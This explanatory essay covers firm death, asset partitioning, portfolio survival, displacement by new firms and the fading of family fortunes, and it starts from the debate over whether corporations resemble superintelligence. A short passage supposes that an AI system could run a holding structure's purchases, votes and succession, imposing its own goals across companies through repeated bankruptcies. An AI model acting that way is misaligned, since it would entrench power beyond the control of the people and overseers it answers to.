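# Firm death, lasting capital owners and AI-run holding structures

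## Firms, their owners and what it means for power to last

Firm death is the end of a company as a separate organisation. Some companies go bankrupt, some sell what they have and close, and many are absorbed by a larger company that buys them. The capital owner is whoever holds the claim on a company's profits and assets, whether a person, a family, a foundation, a fund or a state. Large owners usually hold claims on many companies at once, so the end of one company is seldom the end of its owner. Economic power can therefore last in two ways. One company may keep it for a long time (firm-level persistence), or an owner may keep it while the companies it owns come and go (owner-level persistence).

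The difference matters in an argument about artificial intelligence. Writers on AI safety worry about superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, and a common reply is that corporations are already superintelligent. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that a corporation fits the textbook computer science definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Most of a corporation's knowledge is in the heads of its staff, but Kuipers thinks a big corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, and he cites Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as evidence. He calls corporations "potentially immortal" and thinks this matters a good deal for money, because they can last the several decades that compound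 interest takes to become really powerful. Kolt (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Superintelligence and Law*, writing that the law has had to deal for centuries with harm from corporations and governments, which have superhuman capabilities, and that its record is mixed.

Critics of the comparison mostly point to what corporations cannot do. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, grants that Boeing designs a better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. But it argues that a company the size of Microsoft would probably have played the board game Go in 2010 little better than the best player it employed, because a game of Go cannot be split into thousands of tasks for people to do in parallel. A company also cannot redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI system might improve its own algorithms. AISafety.info, an introductory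 site, makes a similar point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories. Corporations come closest to his "collective" superintelligence but lack the kinds based on speed or quality of thought (ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity).

Another reply is based on lifespan rather than ability. In *The singularity already happened*, Wei observes that most corporations don't live as long as the average human, and suspects that this is too short to carry out a long-term plan to destroy humanity. He gives no figures. Kuipers agrees that corporations can run out of money, merge or be taken over, but he concludes nearly the opposite, that because the weak ones die, the survivors are those most intent on gathering and protecting wealth.

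An objection to Wei's reply is that a company's owners do not disappear when it fails. A shareholder in a failed firm normally keeps her other shares, and she may own part of whatever replaces it. In principle, she could then pursue a plan through a series of companies, even if it takes longer than any one of them lasts. Whether this works depends on how the law treats a failed company's debts.

### What a company is in law

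*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that most legal systems recognise two sorts of person. Natural persons are human beings, and juridical persons are all other entities to which the law gives rights and duties, most commonly business corporations. Legal personality means that the company itself owns the factory, signs the lease and appears in court, while the shareholders own shares in the company.

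The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, identify two essential attributes of a legal entity. It needs managers with authority to commit it to contracts (in a corporation, the board of directors) and a pool of assets that creditors can claim if it breaks those contracts. A human trader has both, because the law lets her creditors claim everything she owns. A legal entity differs in that its pool is separate from the property of its owners and managers. Hansmann and Kraakman call this separation asset partitioning, and *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) describes their theory as unrivaled among business-law scholars.

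The law separates a company's assets from its owners' assets in two ways. Limited liability, also called defensive partitioning, protects owners from the company's creditors, who cannot take a shareholder's house to pay the company's debts. Affirmative partitioning protects the company from its owners' creditors. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, the company's own creditors still have first claim on its assets, and her personal creditors can at most take over her shares. They then have only the rights she had as a shareholder, and can usually force a liquidation only if the holders of a majority of the shares agree. In the simplest kind of partnership, by contrast, the creditors of one bankrupt partner can generally force the whole business to close.

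Hansmann and Kraakman regard the company's protection from its shareholders' creditors as the essential half, because no set of private contracts could produce it. The founders would have to bargain with every creditor of every shareholder, including future ones. This protection also affects how long a company can last. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, notes that a corporation has no fixed term of life because investors and their heirs need not dissolve it to get their money out. Either the company or its owners can outlast the other.

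A firm can fail without ruining its shareholders, as an example from Hansmann and Kraakman shows. A holding company's only assets are all the shares of two subsidiaries, one running hotels and the other oil fields. Hansmann and Kraakman use the example to explain why such companies can borrow cheaply, since a firm that supplies linen to the hotels can judge the hotel business and doesn't need to learn about oil. The same structure also limits losses in a bankruptcy. In this illustration, with invented figures, the hotel company has assets worth $100 million and owes $140 million, while the oil company is worth $300 million after its debts. When the hotel company fails, its creditors divide the $100 million and lose the other $40 million. They have no claim on the oil company, the holding company or the holding company's owners. The owners lose whatever they invested in the hotels but keep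 the oil company, which is still worth $300 million.

If hotels and oil had been two divisions of one company, the hotel creditors would have collected their full $140 million and the shareholders would have been left with $260 million. The combined company could have paid its debts, so it would not have gone bankrupt. Hansmann and Kraakman note that smaller and more specialised pools of assets end up in bankruptcy proceedings more often. An owner who divides a business this way may therefore see more firms die but lose less each time, which makes a high rate of company failure harder to read as a sign that owners are weak.

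Limited liability does not protect owners completely. An owner who sees the hotel company failing will want to move its assets to the oil company before the creditors arrive, and the law has several doctrines against this. Courts may undo such transfers. They may also "pierce the corporate veil", holding the owners liable, when someone has used the company for fraud or injustice. Hansmann and Kraakman consider these protections far from perfect. Lawmakers also decide how much owners lose when a firm dies, and their choices have varied. From 1849 to 1931, shareholders in California corporations were liable without limit for their proportion of unpaid debts, so a holder of five per cent of the hotel company would have owed $2 million of the missing $40 million. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, shareholders in many US banks could lose a further sum up to the face value of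 their shares, and in some cases up to twice that. According to the history that Langlois relies on, widely held public companies did not need full limited liability to spread.

### Wealth, control and purpose

So far "power" has meant money. An owner's claim on wealth comes from cash-flow rights, which entitle the owner to a share of a company's profits and of the proceeds if the company is sold. Owners can also have control rights, which let them choose the directors and decide major actions, usually by voting. Langlois defines ownership as both together, in the form of residual rights. The owner gets what is left after everyone with a contract has received what they are owed, and decides whatever the contracts leave open.

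Some scholars deny that shareholders own the company at all. In their view the company is a person, nobody can own a person, and shareholders own only their shares. Langlois rejects this, but he does not claim that shareholders run things from day to day. Managers have a great deal of control in practice, and following Hansmann he takes this as the very reason to keep legal ownership out of their hands, since managers who were also owners in law could pursue their own aims without check. Either way, a claim on wealth can last for generations in the hands of someone who decides very little. (How votes turn a minority stake into command of a whole group of companies is a large subject of its own.)

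A coordinated purpose, meaning an aim that several people or companies pursue over a long time while adjusting their actions to one another, is harder to pin down. It is unclear whether even one company can have such a purpose. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the philosophical dispute. On one view, a group has intentions only "as if", by analogy with a human being or because a legal system declares that it does. On the other, firms, courts and states really are goal-directed agents, because social science could not otherwise make sense of what they do. The practical evidence seems to favour a modest view of company purpose. People inside a company have conflicting aims, as Arbital points out, and an executive may pass up profit for the company because she fears being prosecuted herself.

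A company's purpose also passes poorly to the next company. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* argues that much of a corporation's character comes from a few key officers, and a chief executive cannot split in two when the company founds an offshoot. If a company's distant descendants do not much resemble it, competition among firms does not build up traits over generations as natural selection does. This counts against Kuipers's picture of corporations bred for survival. It also limits the objection to Wei. His reply concerned long-term plans, and shareholders keeping their shares shows only that wealth can outlast the firm. For a plan to survive too, the owner must have had one, must have enough votes in the next company to impose it, and must find managers who will carry it out.

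### Whose power?

The answer also depends on who is supposed to hold the power. Four kinds of holder come up in these discussions, and all four are often called "owners".

- **A named family.** Its members die, marry and quarrel, and its power lasts only if particular descendants still hold enough of the property.
- **The owning class as a whole.** This is everybody who holds substantial capital. Its membership could change completely over a century while its share of all wealth stayed the same.
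- **A pool of capital**, such as a university endowment. It has beneficiaries but no owner in the full sense, and no heirs to divide it. Hansmann and Kraakman found the strongest partition of all around entities like charitable trusts, where a beneficiary's creditors cannot reach even the beneficiary's interest.
- **A manager who votes other people's shares**, for instance the manager of an index fund. Such institutional investors can have a great deal of control with almost no claim on the wealth, and they lose it when their clients leave.

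In the hotel example, suppose that before the failure a family owned 60 per cent of the holding company, an endowment owned 15 per cent, and a fund manager voted the remaining 25 per cent on behalf of savers. After the failure, a new company buys the hotels from the bankrupt one for $100 million. The family puts up $55 million, and investors new to the business put up the other $45 million. The hotels keep operating under a new name.

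| Holder | Wealth in the hotels | Control of the hotels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family | Lost the old stake, paid for a new one | Continues, with a majority of votes before and after | Continues only if the family had a plan and the new managers follow it |
| The owning class | Remains in private investors' hands | Passes between members | None to lose, unless the members were acting together |
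| The endowment | Ends, though its oil stake remains | Its minority vote ends | Its charitable aims continue without hotels |
| The fund manager | Never had any; the savers took the loss | Ends, unless the fund buys into the new company | Its voting policy continues at other companies |

The bankruptcy ended the endowment's power over the hotels but not the family's. The family did have to pay for the same hotels twice, which it could do only because it had money elsewhere. An owner whose whole fortune was in hotels could not have bought them back. If a complete newcomer had bought them instead, the family would have lost both its wealth in the hotels and its control of them, while the owning class would have lost neither.

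The mortality reply depends on the death of firms having limited economic power in the past. Other things may have limited it instead, such as owners' spending, division among heirs, taxes, war, and new rivals that the old owners had no stake in.

The other question is whether lasting owners would be a greater danger than lasting firms if a portfolio could be run for the same aims through any number of bankruptcies. A holding structure is one or more legal entities whose main business is to own other companies, like the parent of the hotels and the oil fields. An AI system might one day decide what such a structure buys, how it votes and who takes over next, whoever legally owns it. The AI system would not need to be a legal person. Chesterman opposes legal personhood for AI systems for now, arguing that a corporation's decisions trace back to human beings and an AI system's may not. The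 main worry is purpose, the part of power that human owners pass on least reliably. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that companies run by AI agents would tend to take on the goals of the AI systems at the top, and Arbital expects a superintelligence to be able to run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

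## How a portfolio survives the death of its companies

The owners of the bankrupt hotel company lost everything they had invested in it. Shareholders often do better when another company buys theirs, or when it closes with money left over after paying its debts. Even a company that ends in bankruptcy may have paid its shareholders a great deal in earlier decades.

In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder (2018) measured how much these endings differ, using 25,967 common stocks that traded on the main US exchanges between July 1926 and December 2016. For each stock, he calculated the lifetime return to an investor who bought it when it first appeared in the records, reinvested every dividend in it, and held it until it left the market or the period ended. He compared these returns with those on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the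 US government that carry almost no risk.

| Status at the end of 2016 | Stocks | Median lifetime return | Share that beat Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still trading | 4,138 | 64.8% | 60.1% |
| Gone through merger, exchange of shares or liquidation | 12,560 | 103% | 63.0% |
| Gone because the stock exchange removed it | 9,187 | −92.0% | 6.8% |

The median stock that disappeared through a merger or similar event did better than the median stock that was still trading. Bessembinder attributes this to takeovers, which typically raise the value of the company's shares. The heavy losses came from stocks that the exchanges removed, often because the price had fallen too low or the company was short of capital. Mergers and similar events ended more stocks than the exchanges did, so a count of vanished companies overstates what their owners lost. The merger group also includes liquidations,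 so the figures do not measure takeovers alone. Young private firms show a similar mix of endings. *Startups and Stanford University* (2017) reports that about a third of the firms in its sample had closed and other companies had bought a quarter.

The money a company pays its shareholders over its life can matter more to them than its eventual failure. General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, and its main shares left the exchange at $0.61, down from $93 less than a decade before. If the shares had fallen to zero, an investor who had reinvested every dividend in GM would have had nothing left. But GM had paid more than $64 billion in dividends over the decades and bought back some of its shares, and shareholders could use that money elsewhere. By Bessembinder's measure of total dollar gains to shareholders, GM ranked eighth among all US companies up to 2016.

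An owner whose company dies keeps her economic power only if what she receives for it stays invested. If a buyer pays with its own shares, she automatically becomes a part-owner of the buyer, but if it pays cash, she has to buy something else. An index fund, which holds the companies on a published list, usually in proportion to their market value, reinvests by rule. When a takeover or bankruptcy removes a company from the list, the fund puts whatever it received into the remaining companies and any replacement, and the fund's investors may never learn that the company died.

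### A portfolio of 100 firms

An invented example shows how much recovery and reinvestment matter. An owner puts $1 million into each of 100 companies, and every company has a 7 per cent chance of dying in any year. Each company's chance of surviving 30 years is 0.93 to the power of 30, or about 11 per cent, so about 11 of the original 100 remain. The owner wants the portfolio to grow by 5 per cent a year, which would turn $100 million into $432 million over those 30 years.

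In an average year, 93 per cent of the portfolio survives and grows at a rate g. The other 7 per cent dies and pays back a fraction R of its value at the start of the year. The growth that the survivors need then follows from

0.93 × (1 + g) + 0.07 × R = 1.05

The survivors must grow by about 12.9 per cent a year if the owner recovers nothing from dead companies, or by about 8.4 per cent if the owner recovers 60 per cent of the dead companies' value. The table adds a case in which every death is a takeover at a price 20 per cent above the company's earlier value. It assumes the owner reinvests all the recovered money in companies with the same growth and risk of death.

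| Recovered from each dead company | Yearly growth survivors need | Value of original companies after 30 years | Value of companies bought later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9% | $432 million | None |
| 60% of its value | 8.4% | $127 million | $305 million |
| 120% of its value | 3.9% | $35 million | $397 million |

With 60 per cent recovered, about 70 per cent of the final fortune is in companies the owner did not hold at the start. If she had spent the recovered money instead, she would have only the $127 million, growth of less than 1 per cent a year. With nothing recovered, she still reaches $432 million, but her holdings, which were broad at the start, are all in 11 companies worth an average of $38 million each, even though she never sold a share.

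At a death rate of 7 per cent a year, just under half of the companies are still alive after ten years. *Startups and Stanford University* cites a similar earlier finding, that about half of firms were dead ten years after their creation. The rate is unlikely to stay constant, though. Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020), in *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years in market*, found that the failure rate of new US firms mostly falls with age over their first five years. A portfolio of 100 established companies would therefore probably lose fewer than 89 in 30 years.

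Owning more companies also lowers the risk of losing everything. If dead companies pay nothing and the owner never buys another, someone with one company has an 89 per cent chance of having nothing after 30 years. With ten companies the chance is 30 per cent, and with 100 it is about one in 170,000. These figures hold only if companies die independently. Real companies tend to fail together in recessions, so the risk for an owner of 100 companies is higher than one in 170,000.

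### A century of US shares

Real companies differ far more than the ones in the example. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extends Bessembinder's earlier work to 29,754 common stocks, issued by 29,081 firms, from January 1926 to December 2025. The data come from the Center for Research in Security Prices, which keeps the standard record of US share prices. The financial journalist Robin Powell notes that the new paper has not yet been peer-reviewed but uses the same methods as the 2018 study, which has been.

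The median stock lost 6.9 per cent over its lifetime. Only 48.2 per cent of stocks made any gain, and about 41 per cent beat Treasury bills. According to Morningstar's *Unconventional wisdom*, which reports the paper's results, the median stock stayed on the market for 6.8 years and the average one for 11.7. An earlier paper by Bessembinder, described in Sherwood News' *A time traveler's guide to the stock market*, counted more than 10,000 stocks that lasted five years or less. These figures give some support to Wei's observation that most corporations die younger than people do, but a firm may exist for years before it lists its shares and may continue as a private company after they leave the exchange.

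The whole market did far better than the typical stock. Over the century, a dollar spread across all stocks in proportion to their value, with dividends reinvested, grew at 10.1 per cent a year to $15,041, while a dollar in Treasury bills grew at 3.3 per cent a year to about $25. Bessembinder puts average inflation at roughly 3 per cent a year (Morrow 2026, *The last century was great for US stocks*), so the $15,041 would buy about what $800 bought in 1926. No family earned this return, since the calculation leaves out taxes and fees and assumes that nobody spent anything for a hundred years. But it shows that wealth can grow even as a very large number of companies die. Bessembinder's 2018 study found only 36 stocks that had traded for all 90 years it covered.

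Percentage returns don't reflect a company's size, so Bessembinder also measures what he calls shareholder wealth creation, in dollars. For each month, he multiplies the company's starting market value by the difference between the stock's return and the Treasury bill return. If a company worth $10 billion returns 2 per cent in a month when bills return 0.3 per cent, it has created $170 million. If it only matches the bill return, it has created nothing. He then compounds each monthly amount to the end of the period at the Treasury bill rate and adds up the results.

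Very few companies account for the century's net gain of $91 trillion. About 59 per cent of firms did worse than Treasury bills and together lost their shareholders $10.7 trillion. Another 37 per cent gained just enough to cancel those losses. The remaining 1,082 firms, 3.7 per cent of all firms, account for the whole net gain, and just 46 firms account for half of it. For the years up to 2016, 89 firms accounted for half. The number fell mostly because of the nine years from 2017 to 2025, when shareholders gained more ($48 trillion) than in the previous nine decades combined ($43 trillion). Just 13 firms accounted for half of that $48 trillion.

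Bessembinder leaves open whether artificial intelligence will strengthen this winner-take-all tendency or let a larger number of specialised firms do well. The concentration extends beyond the United States. In *Long-Term Shareholder Returns*, Bessembinder, Chen and colleagues studied more than 64,000 stocks around the world from 1990 to 2020 and found that 2.4 per cent of firms accounted for all the net wealth creation.

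### Why the winners reward broad owners

Results can become this lopsided even if no company is better than any other. Bessembinder's 2018 study gives the example of a stock that rises or falls by 20 per cent each year with equal probability. After two years, an investor has a one in four chance of a 44 per cent gain, a one in two chance of a 4 per cent loss, and a one in four chance of a 36 per cent loss. The average return is zero, but the investor loses money three times out of four. Over more years, the typical result falls further below the average, because a shareholder can lose no more than she invested, while there is no limit to what she can gain from a rare long run of good years.

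The 30 stocks that grew most over the century did so without spectacular annual returns. Their median return was 13.0 per cent a year, but they stayed on the market for an average of about 94 years. Altria, the tobacco company formerly called Philip Morris, grew the most, returning 16.5 per cent a year and turning one dollar into $4.4 million.

This pattern is dangerous for a concentrated owner, because she will probably miss the few stocks that pull up the average. Bessembinder ran simulations that picked one stock at random each month and linked the monthly returns together. Over 90 years, 96 per cent of the simulations did worse than the whole market and about 73 per cent did worse than Treasury bills. Holding even a few more stocks improved the odds. Over a decade, a single random stock beat Treasury bills 47.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.3 per cent for portfolios of five and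 93.1 per cent for portfolios of 100. The simulated owner changes stocks every month, so unlike a family that keeps its shares in one company, she never stays with a failing one. The most common lifetime result for an actual stock was a loss of about 100 per cent.

Based on the 2026 figures, someone who picked ten firms at random from the century's full list would have about a 32 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,082 that account for the net gain. With 100 firms the chance rises to 98 per cent, but the chance of including one of the top 46 is still only about 15 per cent. An owner of the whole market has all 46 without having to identify them in advance, and they automatically become a larger part of her portfolio as they grow.

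Concentrated owners still make many of the largest fortunes. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* observes that people lucky enough to buy Xerox or Apple at the start will end up richer than investors who knew what they were doing. Such a fortune remains tied to one company until the owner sells some of the shares, which is one reason to expect turnover among the richest families. Today's richest owners are a misleading guide to how durable concentrated ownership is, because the owners whose companies failed are no longer on the list.

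### Displacement by new firms

A broad owner can only benefit from companies whose shares she can buy. SpaceX, Elon Musk's space and AI company, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.2 trillion, Sherwood News reported. It then joined the Nasdaq 100, an index that many funds copy, so those funds had to buy its shares at roughly the full market price. The earlier gains had gone to those who held shares while the company was private.

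A young company's rapid growth can enrich existing owners or reduce their share of total wealth, depending on when they can buy in. Nvidia, which alone accounts for 9.3 per cent of the net wealth that US stocks created after 2016, had been on the stock market since 1999, so everyone who held the whole market owned some of it throughout. When existing owners lose share to new firms they do not hold, the loss is called displacement.

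*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) treats this as a risk that affects the whole economy. In its model, innovation increases competition, which reduces existing firms' profits and the value of older workers' skills. Generations cannot share this risk with each other. In a related model by Kogan and co-authors, workers gain from new technology, but newer generations of shareholders still benefit at the expense of existing firms and their shareholders.

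In the model in *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015), firms founded in a given year take a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the economy's output, and all older firms together keep the remaining e^(−u). If u is 0.02, the new firms take about 2 per cent. A very small number of people, chosen at random, receive the successful new firms. Everyone else has to sell some of what they already own to buy shares in those firms later.

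The model assumes that investors cannot avoid this by paying future founders now for a share of whatever they will one day create. Gârleanu and colleagues defend the assumption by citing earlier work on start-up finance. A founder's skill cannot belong to anybody else, which limits how much outsiders will invest in a new venture and leaves the founder with much of the gain. AI systems that could do a founder's work for existing owners would weaken this assumption. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (2022), an incomplete draft by Gârleanu and Panageas, explores a partial escape by modelling the financial industry as a costly way to share the risk more widely. Buying start-ups also gives only partial protection, because the existing company has to pay the founders for the growth that everyone already expects.

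To measure displacement in the United States, Gârleanu and colleagues compared the total dividends that people received from companies with the dividends per share of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Both series begin around 1960. The second series tracks what an investor gets from a fixed stake in the index as companies enter and leave it, and it grew about 2 per cent a year more slowly than the first. The gap came largely from new companies entering the index, since the two series moved together once the researchers added back the shares issued to bring those companies in.

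If an owner's share of all company wealth shrinks by 2 per cent a year, she keeps about 55 per cent of her original share after 30 years and about 13 per cent after a century. She may still become much richer. Suppose the $100 million portfolio starts as 1 per cent of all company wealth and grows by 5 per cent a year after the owner's spending, while all company wealth grows by about 7.1 per cent a year. After 30 years she has $432 million, but all company wealth has risen from $10 billion to about $79 billion, so her share has fallen to 0.55 per cent.

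Displacement of this kind limits individual owners more than owners as a class, because successful founders become large owners themselves. It also comes unevenly, but Gârleanu and colleagues estimate that existing owners received some compensation for the risk, amounting to about one third of the extra return that US shares earned over safe assets between 1966 and 2012.

The 2 per cent gap is a rough guide to what any one owner loses. A medium-sized company that joins the S&P 500 counts as a newcomer to the index, but an investor who holds the whole market already owned it. A rich family may also have had stakes in some newcomers while they were private.

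The calculation of 55 per cent applies to an owner who spends all her dividends, as the investors in the model do. An owner who instead used dividends worth about 2 per cent of her portfolio each year to buy more shares would offset the dilution and keep her share of the total unchanged. If she reinvested more, her share would rise, even with new firms arriving at the same rate. Displacement at this pace reduces a fortune's share of total wealth only when spending, taxes or other outflows leave too little to reinvest.

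## Why most family fortunes shrink and some advantage remains

A family with a broad portfolio can survive the bankruptcy of many companies it invests in and still become relatively less wealthy, because it pays taxes, spends, gives money away and divides the rest among its children. Each of these is a drain, which means anything that lowers an owner's share of total wealth over time.

### The drain equation

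With each term as a yearly percentage, the change in a fortune's share of total wealth is approximately

return − taxes − spending − gifts − growth of total wealth

The last term accounts for displacement by new firms, since those firms add to total wealth whether or not the family owns any of them. A gift to a charitable foundation counts as a drain on the family, although the foundation may keep the capital invested.

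Suppose that, after inflation, a family earns 7 per cent a year on its fortune, pays 1.5 per cent in taxes, spends 2 per cent and gives away 0.5 per cent. The fortune then grows by 3 per cent a year. If total wealth also grows by 3 per cent, the family keeps the same share of it indefinitely. At that rate, $100 million becomes $243 million after 30 years and about $1.4 billion after 90.

Each heir does worse than the family as a whole. If the number of heirs doubles every 30 years and they split the fortune equally, each one's share of total wealth halves each generation. This has the same effect as a further drain of about 2.3 per cent a year. After 90 years the founder has eight heirs, each with an eighth of her share. Each still has about $179 million in the founder's money, more than she started with.

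Small changes in the rates have large effects over 90 years. Only spending varies in the table, which shows each result as a percentage of the founder's original share of total wealth.

| Yearly spending | Family after 30 years | Each of 2 heirs | Family after 90 years | Each of 8 heirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 4% | 56% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| Nothing | 178% | 89% | 565% | 71% |

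A fall in the return from 7 to 5 per cent would do as much damage as the higher spending. Even heirs who spent nothing would each fall behind the founder, because the 2 per cent they saved would be slightly less than the 2.3 per cent lost to division. Leaving everything to one child removes that loss, and marrying an equally rich heir offsets it.

### The Forbes 400

Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, use this kind of reasoning against the economist Thomas Piketty, who warned that inherited fortunes could come to dominate society. Piketty starts from the observation that the return on capital usually exceeds the economy's growth rate. Arnott and colleagues, who work in investment management, reply that a family's fortune can grow only by what remains of the return after taxes, spending, gifts and division among heirs. They list ten drains on wealth and suppose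 that each costs 1 per cent a year. A return of 5 per cent then becomes a loss of 5 per cent, and the fortune halves every 14 years.

The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the ten drains overlap. One of them, low investment returns, contradicts the 5 per cent return assumed in the calculation. Another, the wish to keep up with rising living standards, reduces the fortune only when the heirs act on it by spending more.

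Their stronger evidence comes from the Forbes 400, *Forbes* magazine's annual list of the richest Americans, which began in 1982. Only 34 names from the first list were still there in 2014. Many of the others had died (the average age in 1982 was 62), so Arnott and colleagues also counted descendants, whom they identified mainly by surname. By that count, 69 of the original 297 families remained, with 39 per cent of the list's wealth. Averaged over all starting years, the families on any one list held less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later.

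Those figures compare rich families with each other. To see how the fortunes themselves did, Arnott and colleagues compared them with a portfolio of 60 per cent large US shares and 40 per cent bonds. Without taxes or spending, that portfolio would have grown 28-fold between 1982 and 2014, or 11.0 per cent a year. Arnott and colleagues' most likely estimate is that the 1982 fortunes grew sixfold, or 5.9 per cent a year. They attribute the 5.1-point gap, which is not far from the 4 points in the example above, to spending, gifts and taxes. Some of the gap may instead reflect poor investments, since owners who concentrate on one company usually earn less than the whole market.

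Both growth figures appear to include inflation. Prices rose about 2.5-fold over those 32 years, so a sixfold gain would still have more than doubled the average family's purchasing power. The paper's subtitle, *The Rich Get Poorer*, is true of these families' share of wealth but not of their living standards.

Older fortunes seem to have faded further. John D. Rockefeller had about $1.35 billion in 1918, or 2 per cent of US annual output. By 2014 the only Rockefeller on the list was his grandson David, with about $3 billion. Relative to output per person, David's fortune was 97 per cent smaller than his grandfather's, a decline of 3.6 per cent a year. But this compares one grandson's wealth with the founder's whole fortune, and by 2014 there were hundreds of Rockefellers.

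The same problem affects families that dropped off the list. Arnott and colleagues assume that such a family had just missed the cut-off, which was about $1.5 billion in 2014, and they call their assumptions heroically optimistic. That description is fair for a family with a single heir. But 50 heirs with $1 billion each would own $50 billion, and the calculation would count only $1.5 billion. A rich list that ranks people individually mostly measures changes in each heir's share, so a family can drop off it without losing any of its combined wealth.

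Selection also exaggerates the decline. The richest people in any year include many who were unusually lucky that year or whose wealth was overestimated, so their later figures tend to be lower even if nothing drains their fortunes.

Arnott and colleagues also followed people who had ranked among the top 30. Relative to the rest of the list, founders' wealth fell by 1.1 per cent a year, their children's by 3.2 per cent and their grandchildren's by 6 per cent. The last figure is probably based on very few people, because heirs from the third generation onwards have recently held only about 2 per cent of the top 30's wealth.

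### Heirs and founders

Matching families by surname can hide surviving wealth. In 1973, 120 descendants of the railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt held a reunion, and Arnott and colleagues report that none of them was a millionaire. But *The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) points out that a branch named Burden kept a good deal of money. Its family office, a private firm that manages one family's investments, was still multiplying the Burden fortune six generations after Vanderbilt. A search for rich people called Vanderbilt would miss it. Matching by surname can also overstate inherited wealth by including money that heirs made in their own businesses.

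Korom and colleagues followed all 1,488 people who appeared on the Forbes 400 between 1982 and 2013 and estimated each person's risk of dropping off the list in any year. After adjusting for age, wealth, industry, death, the age of the fortune and other factors, they found that heirs had about a 40 per cent lower risk than people who had made their own money. However, heirs slipped down the ranking, losing about three places a year relative to the self-made, who were more likely to climb.

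Over the same period, heirs fell from 58 per cent of the list to 33 per cent, and the average age of the fortunes on it fell from 97 years to 48. The share of heirs can fall even if they are less likely than founders to drop off the list, because most newcomers are founders. Arnott and colleagues found that only 10 per cent of people who joined after 2005 had inherited their money.

The 40 per cent figure depends heavily on the statistical model. In the raw counts, 19 per cent of heirs and 22 per cent of self-made people never dropped off. Many founders joined late and had little time to drop off, which biases the raw counts against heirs. But the model compares heirs with founders whose fortunes are equally old. Heirs' fortunes are usually older, and in the model the risk of dropping off rises with a fortune's age until it is about 140 years old. For fortunes of about 39 years, the difference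 between heirs and founders disappeared. The result supports the modest claim that inheriting protects people from sudden falls but not from slow decline.

### Errors in the rich lists

Both studies rely on journalists' estimates. Korom and colleagues describe a comparison by US tax researchers, who found that the wealth reported for tax when listed people died was on average about half the *Forbes* figure. *Forbes* may miss debts and may count a spouse's assets, while families have a reason to report low values. If the magazine overstated every fortune by the same proportion, the ranking would not change, so we can infer little about turnover from this gap alone. Omissions matter more, and the tax researchers found 26 people who had died with enough wealth to qualify but had never appeared on the list.

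Old fortunes are probably the hardest to find. A founder's wealth is mostly in one company, whose share price reporters can look up, but an heir may own small stakes in many companies. A family that sells its company and buys shares in a thousand others, as a broad owner would, makes its wealth safer, but it may then drop off the list because nobody can trace its money. Arnott and colleagues answer that rich people are easy to follow once the magazine has found them. But a large stake in Walmart is easier to follow than a diversified portfolio, so the lists probably exaggerate how fast inherited wealth fades.

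Turnover among the richest families has fallen, according to *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400* (Fernholz and Hagler, 2024). Fernholz and Hagler traced family ties by searching the internet instead of matching surnames, so they counted Steve Jobs and his widow, Laurene Powell Jobs, as one family when she joined the list after his death in 2011. For each year from 1985, they ranked the 200 richest families and compared the ranking with the one five years later. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. Fewer new families entered the top 50 and the top 100, and the top 50's share of the wealth in the data rose from about 35 per cent to almost 55 per cent.

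The list may simply have become more accurate, as Fernholz and Hagler acknowledge. Errors that vary from year to year shuffle the ranking and make families look more mobile than they are. If the true correlation had been 0.75 all along, random errors making up about a quarter of the variation in the early figures could have lowered the measured correlation to 0.55. More deaths among the early members could also explain part of the rise.

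Still, the finding counts against the suggestion by Arnott and colleagues that fortunes are, if anything, eroding faster than they used to. Some of their own figures do too. Eight of the ten richest families of 1982 were still on the list in 2014, six of them in the top ten, whereas five of the ten richest families of 1918 had fallen out of the top 30 by 1930.

### Grandfathers and grandchildren

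The Forbes 400 covers only about one American in a million. *The Gilded Age and Beyond* (Kalsi and Ward, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, studies the much larger top 1 per cent, using US censuses from 1850 to 1940. It uses records that match people across censuses by details such as name, birth year and birthplace. These records provide about 85 million observations of people across ten-year intervals and nearly 15 million grandchildren with known grandparents.

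No census in the period recorded people's net wealth. The early ones recorded property, and those of 1930 and 1940 recorded home values. For the years in between, Kalsi and Ward counted households with more than one live-in servant.

About 72 per cent of people in the top 1 per cent had left it ten years later. The figure was 77 per cent for the decade of the Civil War, but still 71 per cent for the calmer decade before. Of people whose grandfathers had been in the top 1 per cent, 93 per cent were not in it themselves. The remaining 7 per cent is about seven times the share expected if grandfathers' wealth made no difference. The advantage was largest for descendants of the very richest men.

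| Grandfather's place in the wealth ranking | Grandchildren in the top 1% |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1.9% |
| 98th percentile | 3.7% |
| About the 99.9th percentile | 9.9% |
| Top 0.05% | 13.5% |

For the top 0.1 per cent of grandfathers as a whole, the figure was about 12 per cent. Their grandchildren were also four times as likely as average to have a college degree, at 28 per cent. Only about 3 per cent were themselves in the top 0.1 per cent, but that is some 30 times the average.

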